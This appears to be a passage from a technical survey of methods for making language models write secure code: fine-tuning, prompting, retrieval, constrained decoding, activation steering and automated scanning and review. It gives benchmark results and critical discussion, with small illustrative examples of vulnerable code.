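L_LPO = −ln σ(Δ − γ) − α × Σ (1 − m_s) × ln P(secure tokens)

The markers m_s and m_v are 1 for tokens that differ between the versions and 0 for the rest. The first term is SimPO restricted to the differing tokens. The second applies ordinary training to the rest of the secure version, so that the model keeps writing coherent code.

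GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, each a vulnerable and a secure Python program, from descriptions of known weaknesses. The final set has 9,987 pairs in 431 CWE categories. Static analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, and one round of corrections reduced this to 12.7%. Two further rounds reduced it to 9.4% but made the programs needlessly complicated, and a model trained on them wrote slightly less secure code and was worse at general programming.

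Saqib and colleagues first trained each model on the secure programs alone, with an explanation of the flaw before the code. They then applied DPO, SimPO or LPO. The table shows the share of insecure answers on SecurityEval, a collection of short, risky tasks:

| Model | Before training | Secure examples only | Then DPO | Then SimPO | Then LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
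| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

After training on the secure examples, DPO and SimPO brought almost no further improvement, while LPO reduced the remaining insecure answers by 29% to 64%. This is good evidence for restricting the loss to the changed tokens, but it does not show that ordinary preference tuning fails in general. ProSec achieved large gains with ordinary SimPO. Here, the scores before and after DPO and SimPO were so close that these stages may hardly have changed the models, and other settings might have worked better.

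All four models were better at general programming than before any training. Compared with training on secure examples alone, LPO slightly raised three of the four scores on a version of HumanEval but lowered Mistral's from 37.1% to 28.7%. It also lowered all four scores on a second benchmark, by up to 3.5 points.

### Rewards for individual tokens

In all the methods so far, the final training stage uses text prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write new code during training, scores it, and makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. A single score for a whole program gives little indication of which line earned it. SRCode, the method that Quan and colleagues propose, therefore gives rewards to individual tokens:

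reward for a token = ordinary reward + α (if the token belongs to a secure implementation) + R / N (if the program is vulnerable)

A second language model, the teacher, marks the secure implementations and looks for vulnerabilities. The total penalty depends on how many vulnerabilities it finds and how severe they are, but not on the program's length. The total bonus grows with each token that the teacher marks as secure, so a redundant second check could earn as much as a necessary first one, unless the ordinary reward discourages it.

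The training data contains 2,500 tasks covering 14 types of weakness. The model first learns to detect and repair flaws from prepared answers, then learns to write secure code through the token rewards. Quan and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, mainly on C and C++. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of C and C++ functions that both worked and were secure rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 52 functions, so this gain is probably about five functions. In Python, the share rose from 45.0% to 54.2%.

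The token rewards appear to have been essential. The first stage alone raised the C and C++ score to 32.7%, but adding reinforcement learning without token rewards reduced it to 30.8%. None of the three models scored lower on two tests of general programming, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 3.6 points on one of them.

### Changing selected neurons

Two methods from 2026 try to change fewer weights, or change them more precisely. *GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a small number of neurons control how a model handles security. In this method, a neuron is one output of a layer, with its own row of weights.

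GoodVibe fine-tunes only the neurons that most affect how well a model distinguishes secure code from insecure code. To find them, it shows the model secure and insecure programs and asks it to label each one 0 or 1. It then calculates how strongly a small change to each neuron's weights would affect the error, and selects the 50 most influential neurons in each layer. GoodVibe groups similar neurons, gives each group one shared update and freezes the rest of the model. It trains the selected neurons only on secure examples.

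The dataset contains 4,656 pairs. Across six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the average share of secure code rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. Performance on four tests of general ability fell by about 1% on average, though some models lost more in programming.

LoRA, which does not select neurons, achieved almost the same averages, 87.4% and 75.3%, with about three times as many trainable parameters. The results therefore support the claim that GoodVibe is efficient more strongly than the claim that security depends on a few special neurons. In Java, just asking the original models to write secure code raised their average to 75.0%, nearly as high as GoodVibe's.

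### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before training on some task. Wang and colleagues calculate one vector for secure code and another for vulnerable code, then combine them:

W_new = W_base + (W_secure − W_base) − θ × (W_vulnerable − W_base)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.20, and training moves it to 0.26 in the secure copy and 0.25 in the vulnerable copy. With θ = 1, the new weight is 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.21, so the two changes mostly cancel out. If the vulnerable copy had moved to 0.14 instead, the two changes would reinforce each other and the new weight would be 0.32.

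Ordinary fine-tuning moves most weights in the same direction for secure and vulnerable code, so Wang and colleagues trained the copies with LPO instead. In four of the six models, the two vectors then pointed in largely opposite directions. This is partly a result of the training method, because training the vulnerable copy reverses LPO's preference loss.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on SVEN's 803 pairs. On 17 tasks covering the same CWEs as the training data, every model gave a larger share of answers that worked and were secure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved most, from 60.0% to 96.0%, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B least, from 66.1% to 68.2%. Subtracting the vulnerable vector accounted for 4 to 20 points of the final scores. The share of working answers to these tasks fell by at most 3.6 points, but Wang and colleagues do not report scores on general programming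 tests.

θ was set to 1.5 because that value gave the best average on these 17 tasks, so the reported scores are probably slightly optimistic. A developer can change θ without further training, but very high values produced code that no longer worked.

### How these methods fail

Unchanged code can dilute the training signal. Applying SafeCoder's losses to whole programs instead of only the changed tokens lowered the share of secure code by 12 percentage points in one model and 11 in another. When the secure version is longer than the vulnerable one, SimPO also slightly lowers the probability of a shared opening that both versions need, because it averages over each version's tokens. If the secure version has 200 tokens and the vulnerable one has 180, each token in the opening counts for 1/200 in the secure average and 1/180 in the vulnerable one. LPO ignores shared tokens in its comparison,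 and in DPO the terms for a shared opening cancel exactly.

A stronger push towards security can also make a model worse at programming, so choosing a model by its security score alone can lead developers to pick the worse one. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of ProSec's ordinary-task pairs, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, far lower than in the full version, but the model's general programming score also fell, from 42.8% to between 12% and 15%. Removing the second term from LPO had a similar but milder effect on StarCoder2, where insecure answers fell from 11.4% to 8.0% and the general programming score fell from 38.9% to 27.4%.

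Some of the apparent security comes from models learning what the checker accepts. Saqib and colleagues found that models trained without LPO's second term sometimes wrote code that could not be parsed, and an analyser finds no flaws in such code. ProSec's scores may also be inflated because, as with HexaCoder, the same kind of analyser selected the training pairs and judged the results. Tests that require code to be both functional and secure are harder to pass just by satisfying an analyser. On one such test, Quan and colleagues found that training on SafeCoder's data lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 28.9% to 19.2%.

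GoodVibe's scores have a different weakness. A small language model judged whether each program was secure, and at least one test prompt was to copy text with an unsafe function and use "a long string that will cause a buffer overflow". The model tuned with GoodVibe added a length check, which counted as a success even though the prompt had requested the flaw. Such a prompt doesn't measure how often a model makes security mistakes that nobody asked for.

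The gains do not always extend to weaknesses missing from the training data. SafeCoder raised one model's share of secure code on such weaknesses by almost 10 points, but the shares for three other models changed by between −4 and +1 points. SVEN raised the share from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four CWEs and from 49.1% to 57.3% on a set of thirteen. With task vectors, the gains on four unseen CWEs ranged from 2 to 39 points, depending on the model.

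LPO produced the most encouraging result. Saqib and colleagues removed every CWE that appeared in two of their benchmarks from the training data and retrained StarCoder2. On SecurityEval, 16.6% of its answers were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the full set and 56.3% before any of this training. However, many CWEs are closely related. CWE-77 and CWE-78, for example, are both forms of command injection, and the same defences often prevent both. Removing one could leave examples in the training data that teach nearly the same defences, so a stricter test would remove whole families of weaknesses, such as every kind of injection.

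## What can be changed during generation without retraining?

Without retraining a model, developers can change its output by editing the prompt, restricting which tokens it can choose, or altering the numbers that pass through its layers as it writes. The best-tested approach is to name in the prompt the security weaknesses that are likely in a particular task. This usually works better than a general reminder to write secure code, though how much better varies widely between tests. Anyone can edit a prompt, but normally only whoever runs the model can do the other two.

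### General reminders

Two 2026 studies suggest that asking for secure code achieves little. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python cryptography tasks, with three prompts for each. The neutral prompt asked for production-ready code, the insecure one recommended a risky shortcut, and the secure one asked for good practice. At least one vulnerability appeared in 74.2% of answers to neutral prompts, compared with 71.7% for secure prompts and 76.9% for insecure ones.

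However, these secure prompts went beyond general reminders and stated specific requirements, such as using a new random value for every message or avoiding an outdated hash function. Models often met the requirement but made a different mistake, such as leaving out the authentication step that detects tampering. The figures understate the improvement because an answer that goes from two flaws to one still counts as vulnerable. CIPHER is better evidence that naming one flaw leaves others in place than that reminders do nothing.

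*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested general security instructions on 424 Python tasks. With these instructions, the share of GPT-4o's files with a weakness fell from 76.3% to 72.0%. The share of warnings rated high-severity fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the low-severity share rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Urmi and colleagues conclude that the instructions mostly moved risk between severity levels.

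Percentages of all warnings cannot show this. If the number of low-severity warnings stayed the same, these figures would mean that high-severity warnings halved and the total fell by about a quarter. Some low-severity warnings may even result from improvements. GPT-4o sometimes replaced `os.system`, which runs a command through the shell, with Python's `subprocess` module, and the linter Bandit gives a low-severity warning for almost any use of `subprocess`, even a safe one.

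The tasks come from CyberNative, a public collection of risky coding questions, some of which request an unsafe function by name. GPT-4o replaced or removed the requested construct in 9 or 10 of 15 sampled tasks when given security instructions, and in 3 of 15 without them.

Newer models respond far more strongly to a security reminder on questions from the same collection. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' answers were safe 21.8% of the time without a security reminder and 84.3% of the time with one. Part of this effect may occur because a model sometimes uses an unsafe function at the user's request, and the reminder gives it a reason to depart from that request.

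### Naming the risk

A general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. BRACE, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, does this first:

1. A language model reads the task, before any code exists, and lists weaknesses that the code might contain.
2. Software checks the list against the CWE catalogue and discards any entry that does not exist.
3. The software adds the catalogue's description of each weakness, and the usual defences, to the prompt.
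4. The coding model answers the expanded prompt.

For the user-lookup request, the added text would describe SQL injection and recommend parameterised queries. The results were:

| Test | No security instruction | General reminder | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, four open models: safe answers | 17.8% | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models: safe answers | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
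| CWEval, six open models: at least one of ten attempts works and is secure | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B: single attempts that work and are secure | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

BRACE's advantage over a reminder shrinks from 57 points in the first row to 5 in the last. The first two tests rely on a small model that Xu and colleagues trained to recognise unsafe code. Its labels matched human labels on 84% of 142 generated samples. The last two tests run the code, so they better indicate the benefit a user would see.

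Two further experiments help explain why BRACE works. When the software listed random weaknesses instead of the relevant ones, the four open models produced safe code only 44.2% of the time, so extra security text alone does not explain the gain. When the prompt gave only the number and name of each relevant weakness, with no description or defence, they still produced safe code 88.0% of the time, so the models must have supplied most of the defences themselves.

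The second experiment also suggests that comparing results from names and full descriptions can help diagnose why a model writes unsafe code. For Qwen3-14B in C++, names alone produced 97.2% safe code and full descriptions 97.9%, so naming the right topic was mostly enough. The smaller Qwen3-8B reached 73.2% with names and 94.4% with descriptions, which suggests that it lacked some of the knowledge or could not recall it from the name.

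Gemma 4 31B, which listed the risks, is larger than all four open models in the first row, so it may have identified risks that they would have missed. Those four models reached only 54.9% when they had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts. But Gemma's lists also improved answers from much stronger commercial models, which is hard to explain as a transfer of knowledge.

Safety peaked with warnings about three to five weaknesses, and in C++ it fell below 40% with warnings about 100. Gemma's lists could also be improved, since the weakness each CWEval task was designed to test was among the model's first three suggestions only 58% of the time.

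### A system prompt tuned against a scanner

BRACE writes new advice for every task. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead automates the search for one set of standing instructions that works across many tasks.

SecureForge starts with ordinary requests based on 25 common weaknesses and keeps those for which the target model writes code that the static analyser Semgrep flags. It then rephrases these requests repeatedly to build a larger and more varied set. The rule for moving from one request to a rephrased version is

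chance of moving = min(1, failure rate of new request / failure rate of old request)

If the old request produces flagged code 40% of the time and the new one 20%, the search switches to the new one half the time. This keeps the collection focused on requests that often produce flagged code without limiting it to the worst ones. Finally, a language model rewrites the system prompt using Semgrep's warnings and their line numbers. The software tests each version and develops the best ones further.

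On new Python tasks, the tuned prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48%, with little change in the share of code that passed its tests. They also helped on 203 tasks from developers' real sessions with coding agents. The search costs about $150 per model, and a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

Semgrep both guided the search and scored the results, which may inflate the gains, as with HexaCoder and ProSec. The comparison with simpler prompts is also less demanding than it looks, because the instruction that Einstein and colleagues label "secure" asks for production code without debugging traces but never mentions security. The tuned prompts also beat a stronger version that mentioned security and named the weakness under test. The two exceptions to the general improvement were code injection (CWE-94) and missing authentication (CWE-306). Einstein and colleagues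 suggest that authentication requires design decisions that a single file may not capture.

### Retrieving fixes and warnings

Retrieval adds outside material to the prompt. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) takes this material from 704 past vulnerabilities and their fixes, which SafeCoder's developers had collected. GPT-4o summarises the fixes for each type of weakness into short guidelines. One guideline is to replace `yaml.load()`, which can run code hidden in a file, with `yaml.safe_load()`. A separate program trims each example to the statements that affect the fix or depend on it.

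When a request arrives, the model drafts an answer and describes what could go wrong. RESCUE searches its collection using the draft, the description and the library functions the draft calls. The model then writes the code again with the best guideline and example in its prompt.

On 94 risky tasks, RESCUE raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers that worked and passed a CodeQL scan from 51.2% to 64.8%. Across six models, the average rose from about 58% to 64%. These gains depended on trimming and summarising the example fixes. When Shi and Zhang supplied the original fixes instead, one of three models did slightly better than it had unaided and the other two did worse, probably because the examples contained so much unrelated code. In Xu and colleagues' CWEval test, RESCUE beat a general reminder by only about three points.

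*SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) uses security warnings from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After the model drafts code, SOSecure finds answers that contain similar code and have comments about security. It adds these answers and their comments to a request to review the draft. With this added context, GPT-4o mini fixed 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7% of the flaws in three sets of Python code, compared with 49.1%, 56.5% and 37.5% without it.

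In the third set, 188 of the 240 flaws belong to CWE-94, which here includes leaving debug mode on in the web framework Flask. When those cases are excluded, the fix rates are about 85% with the discussions and 42% without them, so the advantage does not depend on one repeated correction.

A fix can pass the scanner without removing the vulnerability. In one example, a web page ran any command in a visitor's request with `subprocess.call(command, shell=True)`. A retrieved comment warned against `shell=True`, and the model rewrote the line to run the command without a shell. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn count this as fixed, but a visitor could still choose which program the server runs. In another revision, the model's code accepted only commands from a fixed list, which stops the attack.

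Some retrieved comments helped without containing the answer. One discussion recommended replacing `eval`, which can run an attacker's code, with `pickle`, a Python format for storing objects. But `pickle` has the same risk, and the model replaced it with the safer JSON format. The model had not made this change when asked to review the code without the discussion. Retrieval seems to have worked here like BRACE's cues, by directing the model to knowledge it already had.

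Retrieval should help most with knowledge newer than the training data. A maintainer can add a warning to a database the day a flaw becomes public. If a library drops a function, as Flask did with `escape`, the maintainer can correct one entry instead of retraining the model. The main results of RESCUE and SOSecure don't test this advantage, because they don't separate flaws disclosed after the model's training from older ones. The advantage also depends on people continuing to post warnings on developer forums, and Mukherjee and Hellendoorn note that developers have used these forums much less since language models became popular.

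### Forbidding and requiring tokens

Prompts can only influence a model's choices, whereas constrained decoding enforces a rule as the model writes. Consider a C program that turns a number into text:

```c
char text[16];
sprintf(text, "%f", value);                  // forbidden
snprintf(text, sizeof(text), "%f", value);   // required
```

Decoding software can block an unsafe function name while the model generates code. For example, `sprintf` writes past the end of a 16-character array when a very large number needs more space, whereas `snprintf` stops at the limit it is given. Suppose the model gives `sprintf` a probability of 0.75, `snprintf` 0.20 and everything else 0.05. The software sets the probability of `sprintf` to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1, so `snprintf` rises to 0.80. If a forbidden name spans several tokens, the software blocks the token that would complete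 it.

Requiring a phrase is harder, because it has to appear at a sensible point. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* does this with a form of beam search. It extends some partial programs with the next piece of the required phrase, lets the model continue others freely, and keeps the most probable programs at each stage of progress through the phrase. With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, 51.25% of answers both worked and were secure, compared with 33.8% for similar decoding without constraints and 36.3% for SVEN's learned prefix.

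People wrote these constraints by hand for 91 tasks, knowing which weakness each task was meant to test. The result therefore measures how much the constraints help when the weakness is already known, but it does not show how a tool would identify the relevant weakness for a new request.

A constraint of this kind can guarantee that a phrase appears but not that it makes the code secure. The call `snprintf(text, 1000, "%f", value)` contains the required name and can still overflow a 16-byte array. Forbidding concatenation with `+` would not prevent SQL injection, because the model could insert the visitor's name with Python's string formatting. The ban would also block ordinary addition. Rules about who may see which record have no fixed wording that a constraint could require or forbid.

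The software also cannot determine whether an unfinished program will be safe, because the second half may check input that the first half did not. The same paper adapts a method that revises all the tokens of a program together, so the software can assess the whole program.

CoSec, a system from 2024, uses a small model with security training, rather than handwritten rules, to accept or reject the main model's tokens. When Shi and Zhang tested it, the share of answers that both worked and were secure rose only from 51.2% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and fell from 59.3% to 41.9% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The small model has to divide text into the same tokens as the large one, which rules out many pairings.

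### Steering internal activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, look for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes secure code from vulnerable code. They run the model on pairs of examples that differ only in security, then subtract the averages at a chosen layer:

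v = average activation for secure code − average activation for vulnerable code

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. While the model writes new code, the software adds a multiple of it to the current activation a:

a′ = a + α × v

If each activation had only two numbers, the secure average might be (2, 5) and the vulnerable average (2, 1), so v = (0, 4). With α = 0.5, a current activation of (3, 2) becomes (3, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (3, 4). The later layers then compute the next token's probabilities from the changed values. A larger α moves the activation further in the direction of v, but it can also disrupt other information those numbers represent, so developers have to check that the code still works.

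Wendlinger and colleagues found separate patterns for different kinds of weakness, such as memory errors and poor input validation. They report that steering beat earlier methods on several benchmarks. They also measured how closely the activations matched the secure direction during generation, and found that models often represent a flaw internally as they write it.

A more cautious interpretation is that the activations contain information about security that does not determine the next token. Even this may be wrong, because the pattern may reflect something else, such as the added code that misled Cichoń and Dmitruk's classifier. Pairs that differ only in security reduce this risk, and steering is stronger evidence than classification because it changes what the model writes. A useful control would be to steer towards longer code with more checks of any kind. If that improved security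 just as much, the direction would be weak evidence of security knowledge.

Steering uses example code to find the direction, but it adds no new facts to the prompt during generation. If steering makes the code more secure, the model must already have been able to write the defence. BRACE's results with names alone also suggest this.

### Who can use each method

| Method | What someone must supply | Access to the model |
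|---|---|---|
| Reminder or named risks | An instruction, or a model to list the risks | Text only |
| Tuned system prompt | A scanner and a set of test tasks | Text only |
| Retrieval | A maintained collection of fixes or warnings | Text only |
| Constrained decoding | Rules for each kind of task, or a small security model | Token probabilities at every step |
| Activation steering | Pairs of secure and vulnerable code | Internal activations |

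A developer can add a reminder or name a risk in any request. Toolmakers can automate the first three methods even for a hosted model, though this adds some delay. On CWEval, BRACE took about twice as long as a plain reminder, or 1.5 to 1.9 times as long when it reused an earlier list of risks, and RESCUE took about three times as long. A company that runs an open-weight model can use the last two methods, but users of a hosted model would need its provider to apply them.

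## What do linters, CI checks and automated review catch?

Automatic checks can stop insecure code from reaching users after a model has written it. They are much better at catching flaws with a recognisable form, such as a query built by concatenation, than missing rules, such as one that would stop a page from showing one customer another customer's invoice. Even for recognisable flaws, results vary widely. In one comparison, the same two analysers flagged 94% of a model's insecure programs on one benchmark and 4% on another. A model that reviews the code in a second pass finds some of the flaws that analysers miss, but this review costs more and often has to be switched on.

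### One suggestion and five checks

Suppose a coding agent adds this page to a web shop:

```python
app.secret_key = "your-secret-key"

@app.route("/invoice/<number>")
@login_required
def invoice(number):
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=row)
```

A customer who logs in and opens `/invoice/1042` sees invoice 1042, so the page works, but it has three flaws. The secret key is a placeholder, and anyone who guesses it can forge a login, because the web framework, Flask, uses the key to sign the cookies that record who has logged in. The query is open to SQL injection. The code never checks who owns an invoice, so any customer can read any invoice by changing the number in the address.

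Before this code reaches real customers, it can meet up to five checks:

| Check | When it happens | What it covers | What a failure usually triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor filter | Before the code appears, or at each edit | The suggestion itself | The tool blocks the code or shows a warning |
| Linter (a light analyser) | While the programmer edits or saves | One file | A warning beside the line |
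| CI scan | When someone proposes a change | The whole project | A failed check, which can block the merge |
| Model review | When an agent finishes, or on a proposed change | The change and any files the model opens | Comments, often with a suggested fix |
| Human review | Before the merge | The change, plus what the reviewer knows about the business | A request for changes |

Continuous integration (CI) automatically tests and scans every proposed change. These scans often include secret detection, which searches for passwords and access keys left in the code. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix, which scanners can recognise reliably. The text `your-secret-key` has no such prefix and looks like an example, so a scanner built to find leaked keys may ignore it.

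Models often write placeholder keys into code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) found a hard-coded secret key in half of open-weight models' answers to tasks about login cookies. When a scanner finds a real key in a project's history, the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one, because deleting the line leaves the key in older versions.

### Pattern matching and data flow

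The simplest analysers parse code into a tree of calls, names and operators, then search it for dangerous patterns, such as a call to `execute` with a `+` inside the brackets. This method is fast. However, that rule would miss the invoice query, because the code joins the text on one line and runs it on the next. It would also flag a query that joins two constants, even though no visitor can influence them.

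Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. Its rules list sources, where untrusted data enters; sinks, where that data can do harm; and sanitisers, which make the data safe. In the invoice page, the analyser would follow `number` into `query` and then into `execute`, and report a path from source to sink. If the code had first converted `number` to an integer, the analyser could treat the path as safe. CodeQL can follow values across functions, but it must first build a database of the code, so it is better suited to a CI scan than to an editor.

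Neither method would normally find the missing ownership check. The fix is to add `AND customer_id = ?` to the query, but the query needs this condition because of the shop's policy, which nothing in the existing code indicates. A query without the condition would be correct for a public price list.

Flawed logic goes undetected for a similar reason. Suppose a payment function subtracts an amount from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's, but accepts negative amounts. A customer could "send" −£100 and gain £100. The function makes no dangerous calls, and the numbers go where they should. A team can write its own rules for simple policies, such as requiring a login on every page, but the invoice page would pass that rule.

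### What happens to 1,000 suggestions

Meta built a scanner called Code Shield to filter code that language models generate. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's security evaluation of its Llama 3 models, describes the scanner's two layers. The first looks for suspicious patterns within 60 milliseconds and passes any code it flags to a second, more thorough layer, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Nine scans in ten need only the first layer, so most users would not notice the delay.

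To measure accuracy, Meta's researchers labelled 50 completions in each programming language by hand. The scanner's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 96%. Its recall, the share of insecure completions that it flagged, was 79%. If 300 of 1,000 suggestions contain a flaw, these rates give:

- caught: 0.79 × 300 = 237
- missed: 300 − 237 = 63
- false alarms: 237 / 0.96 − 237 ≈ 10

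If the scanner blocked every flagged suggestion, 753 would remain, and the insecure share would fall from 30% to about 8%. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 50 of the 1,000 suggestions were insecure and the scanner flagged secure code at the same rate as before, it would catch about 40 flaws and raise 13 false alarms, for a precision of about 75%.

These rates probably overstate how well Code Shield works, because the completions came from Meta's own benchmark, which uses the same detector to score models. Independent tests of other analysers gave much worse results. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with separate judgements of whether Python programs were secure. It used three benchmarks, judging security with security tests for SecEvalPlus, live exploits for BaxBench,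 and a language model for RiskyPy.

The table applies the detection and false-alarm rates for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested, to the same 1,000 suggestions:

| Scanner and test | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Shield, Meta's sample | 237 | 63 | 10 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, RiskyPy | 281 | 19 | 603 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, BaxBench | 97 | 203 | 250 |
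| Semgrep and Bandit, SecEvalPlus | 13 | 287 | 16 |

Lunghi and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that suit analysers to different degrees, so none of these rows estimates how well analysers perform on everyday code. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which an analyser had already flagged a model's solution. That explains both the high recall and the many false alarms, since the analysers flagged 90% of all working programs. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern for a rule to match. On BaxBench, the most frequent alert is for a network setting that the tasks require, so a team could remove many false alarms by switching off one rule.

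Still, developers could learn little from the alerts on two of the three benchmarks. On RiskyPy, 47.6% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs. On BaxBench, flagged programs were slightly less likely to be insecure than average, at 38.6% against 41.0%.

### Flaws that six analysers missed

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux compared the results of six common analysers with mathematical proofs of flaws in 90 programs, 68 in C and 22 in Python. Together, the analysers flagged two programs and missed the other 97.8%. CodeQL flagged none. Both alerts came from Semgrep, which flagged the use of `strcat`, a risky function for joining text, but did not detect the proven overflow in the same code.

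Many of these flaws resemble the unchecked multiplication in `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. This code contains no forbidden call for a pattern matcher to find. A data-flow analyser also has no source of untrusted data to trace, because the code that supplies `n` is not part of the example. Blain and Noiseux's tool allowed `n` to be any 32-bit number and searched for a value that made the multiplication overflow.

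An analyser that made the same assumption everywhere would also flag programs in which other code limits `n` to 100. The misses reveal a real gap in detection, but closing it would probably produce many more false alarms. The comparison covers only flaws that the researchers' own tool had found, so it cannot show which flaws that tool misses and the others catch. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven selected flaws and succeeded with six, so the proofs did identify some real dangers.

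### Review by a model

When asked to review these programs, the models that had written them recognised 78.7% as vulnerable, much better than the analysers did. Neither this test nor the later test of agents that had copied nearby flaws included secure code, so neither measures how many false alarms such a review would raise.

If a model review worked equally well on the 63 flaws that Code Shield missed in the earlier example, it would find about 50 of them. That estimate is optimistic, because flaws that one check misses are often hard for the next one to find too. For example, Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in Lunghi's benchmarks, so running both adds little. A model review can add more because the model can read the rest of the project. It might detect that the invoice page doesn't check the customer's identity, although every other page in the shop does.

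Whether such a review happens depends on the agent's settings. Anthropic offers a security plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, but a user or administrator has to enable it. After each edit, the plugin checks for risky calls without using a model. When the agent finishes a turn, a model reviews all the changes. A deeper review, which includes the surrounding code, runs whenever the agent commits or uploads its work.

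Anthropic's separate Code Review feature examines proposed changes once an organisation's owner enables it. It focuses on correctness unless a team adds its own guidance. Anthropic's *Automated security reviews in Claude Code* explains that developers can also request a security review with a command or set one up to run automatically on proposed changes. The guide recommends using these reviews alongside manual review.

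According to Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, running the reviews automatically ensures that no code reaches production without a basic security review. This is true only if a team has set up the automatic reviews and sends every change through them. The review posts comments, so to stop insecure code, the team also has to block the merge until someone has dealt with them.

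#### The Kabanov study

Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study measured what extra steps add. It gave four models 200 tasks from two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. In one set-up, the model first wrote a threat model, which lists what an attacker might try and how the code should prevent it. In another, a dedicated security review followed. Lagonsin reports these results:

| Set-up | Answers that worked and were secure |
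|---|---|
| Code only | 24–36% |
| Threat model first | 43–49% |
| Threat model first, security review afterwards | 47–56% |

The threat model produced most of the improvement. Adding the review raised the ends of the range by only 4 and 7 points, but this does not measure how useful a review would be on its own, since the threat model had already prevented some of the flaws a review could have found. Together, the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Each secure, working answer therefore required roughly two to three times as much computing as before.

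A general security reminder added only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. In several cases Kabanov examined, a model named the exact defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. A reviewer could catch such mistakes by comparing the code with the plan.

The first row of the table is somewhat uncertain because two sources describe its figures differently. *The Weather Report*, a page about the study by its funder, Checkmarx, gives 24% to 36% as the share of working code that was secure, while Lagonsin gives it as the share of all answers. Since 83% to 95% of answers worked, the Checkmarx version would mean that 20% to 34% of all answers were both working and secure. Checkmarx sells security tools and so benefits from evidence that models need checking, although it states that Kabanov's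 organisation controlled the experiments and conclusions.

### Repair after an alert

When a check fails, a tool can send the alert back to the model, ask for a new version and scan again. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested this loop on five open models with 1,404 prompts in eight languages, using the detector that powers Code Shield. After each attempt, the model received its earlier versions, the types of weakness found and a request to fix them.

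The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 76.7% after one round of repair using a detector's feedback, 78.4% after two and 79.4% after three. Three rounds removed only about 30% of the insecure results, even though the feedback identified the weaknesses. Some of the remaining insecure results were incomplete answers, which counted as insecure. Later rounds also turned about 1% to 2% of programs from secure to insecure. Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default, with more only for programs that still fail. They did not test whether the repaired programs worked, and they used the same detector for feedback and scoring.

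Better feedback can help models fix security flaws. Yan and colleagues gave models either CodeQL's raw report or an explanation of the flaw with steps for fixing it. GPT-4o's rate of the targeted flaws fell by 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7% on three benchmarks. Explanations worked better than raw reports on two of the three, mainly for models that were good at following instructions.

A tool can also intervene before the program is finished. In a method called Steering, Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each new line. When it raised an alert, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue. They compared this with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code without an analyser, and FDSP, in which it writes several possible fixes based on Bandit's report. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on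 RiskyPy, the results were:

| Method | Programs that worked and were secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 1× | 1× |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 1.7× | 9.6× |

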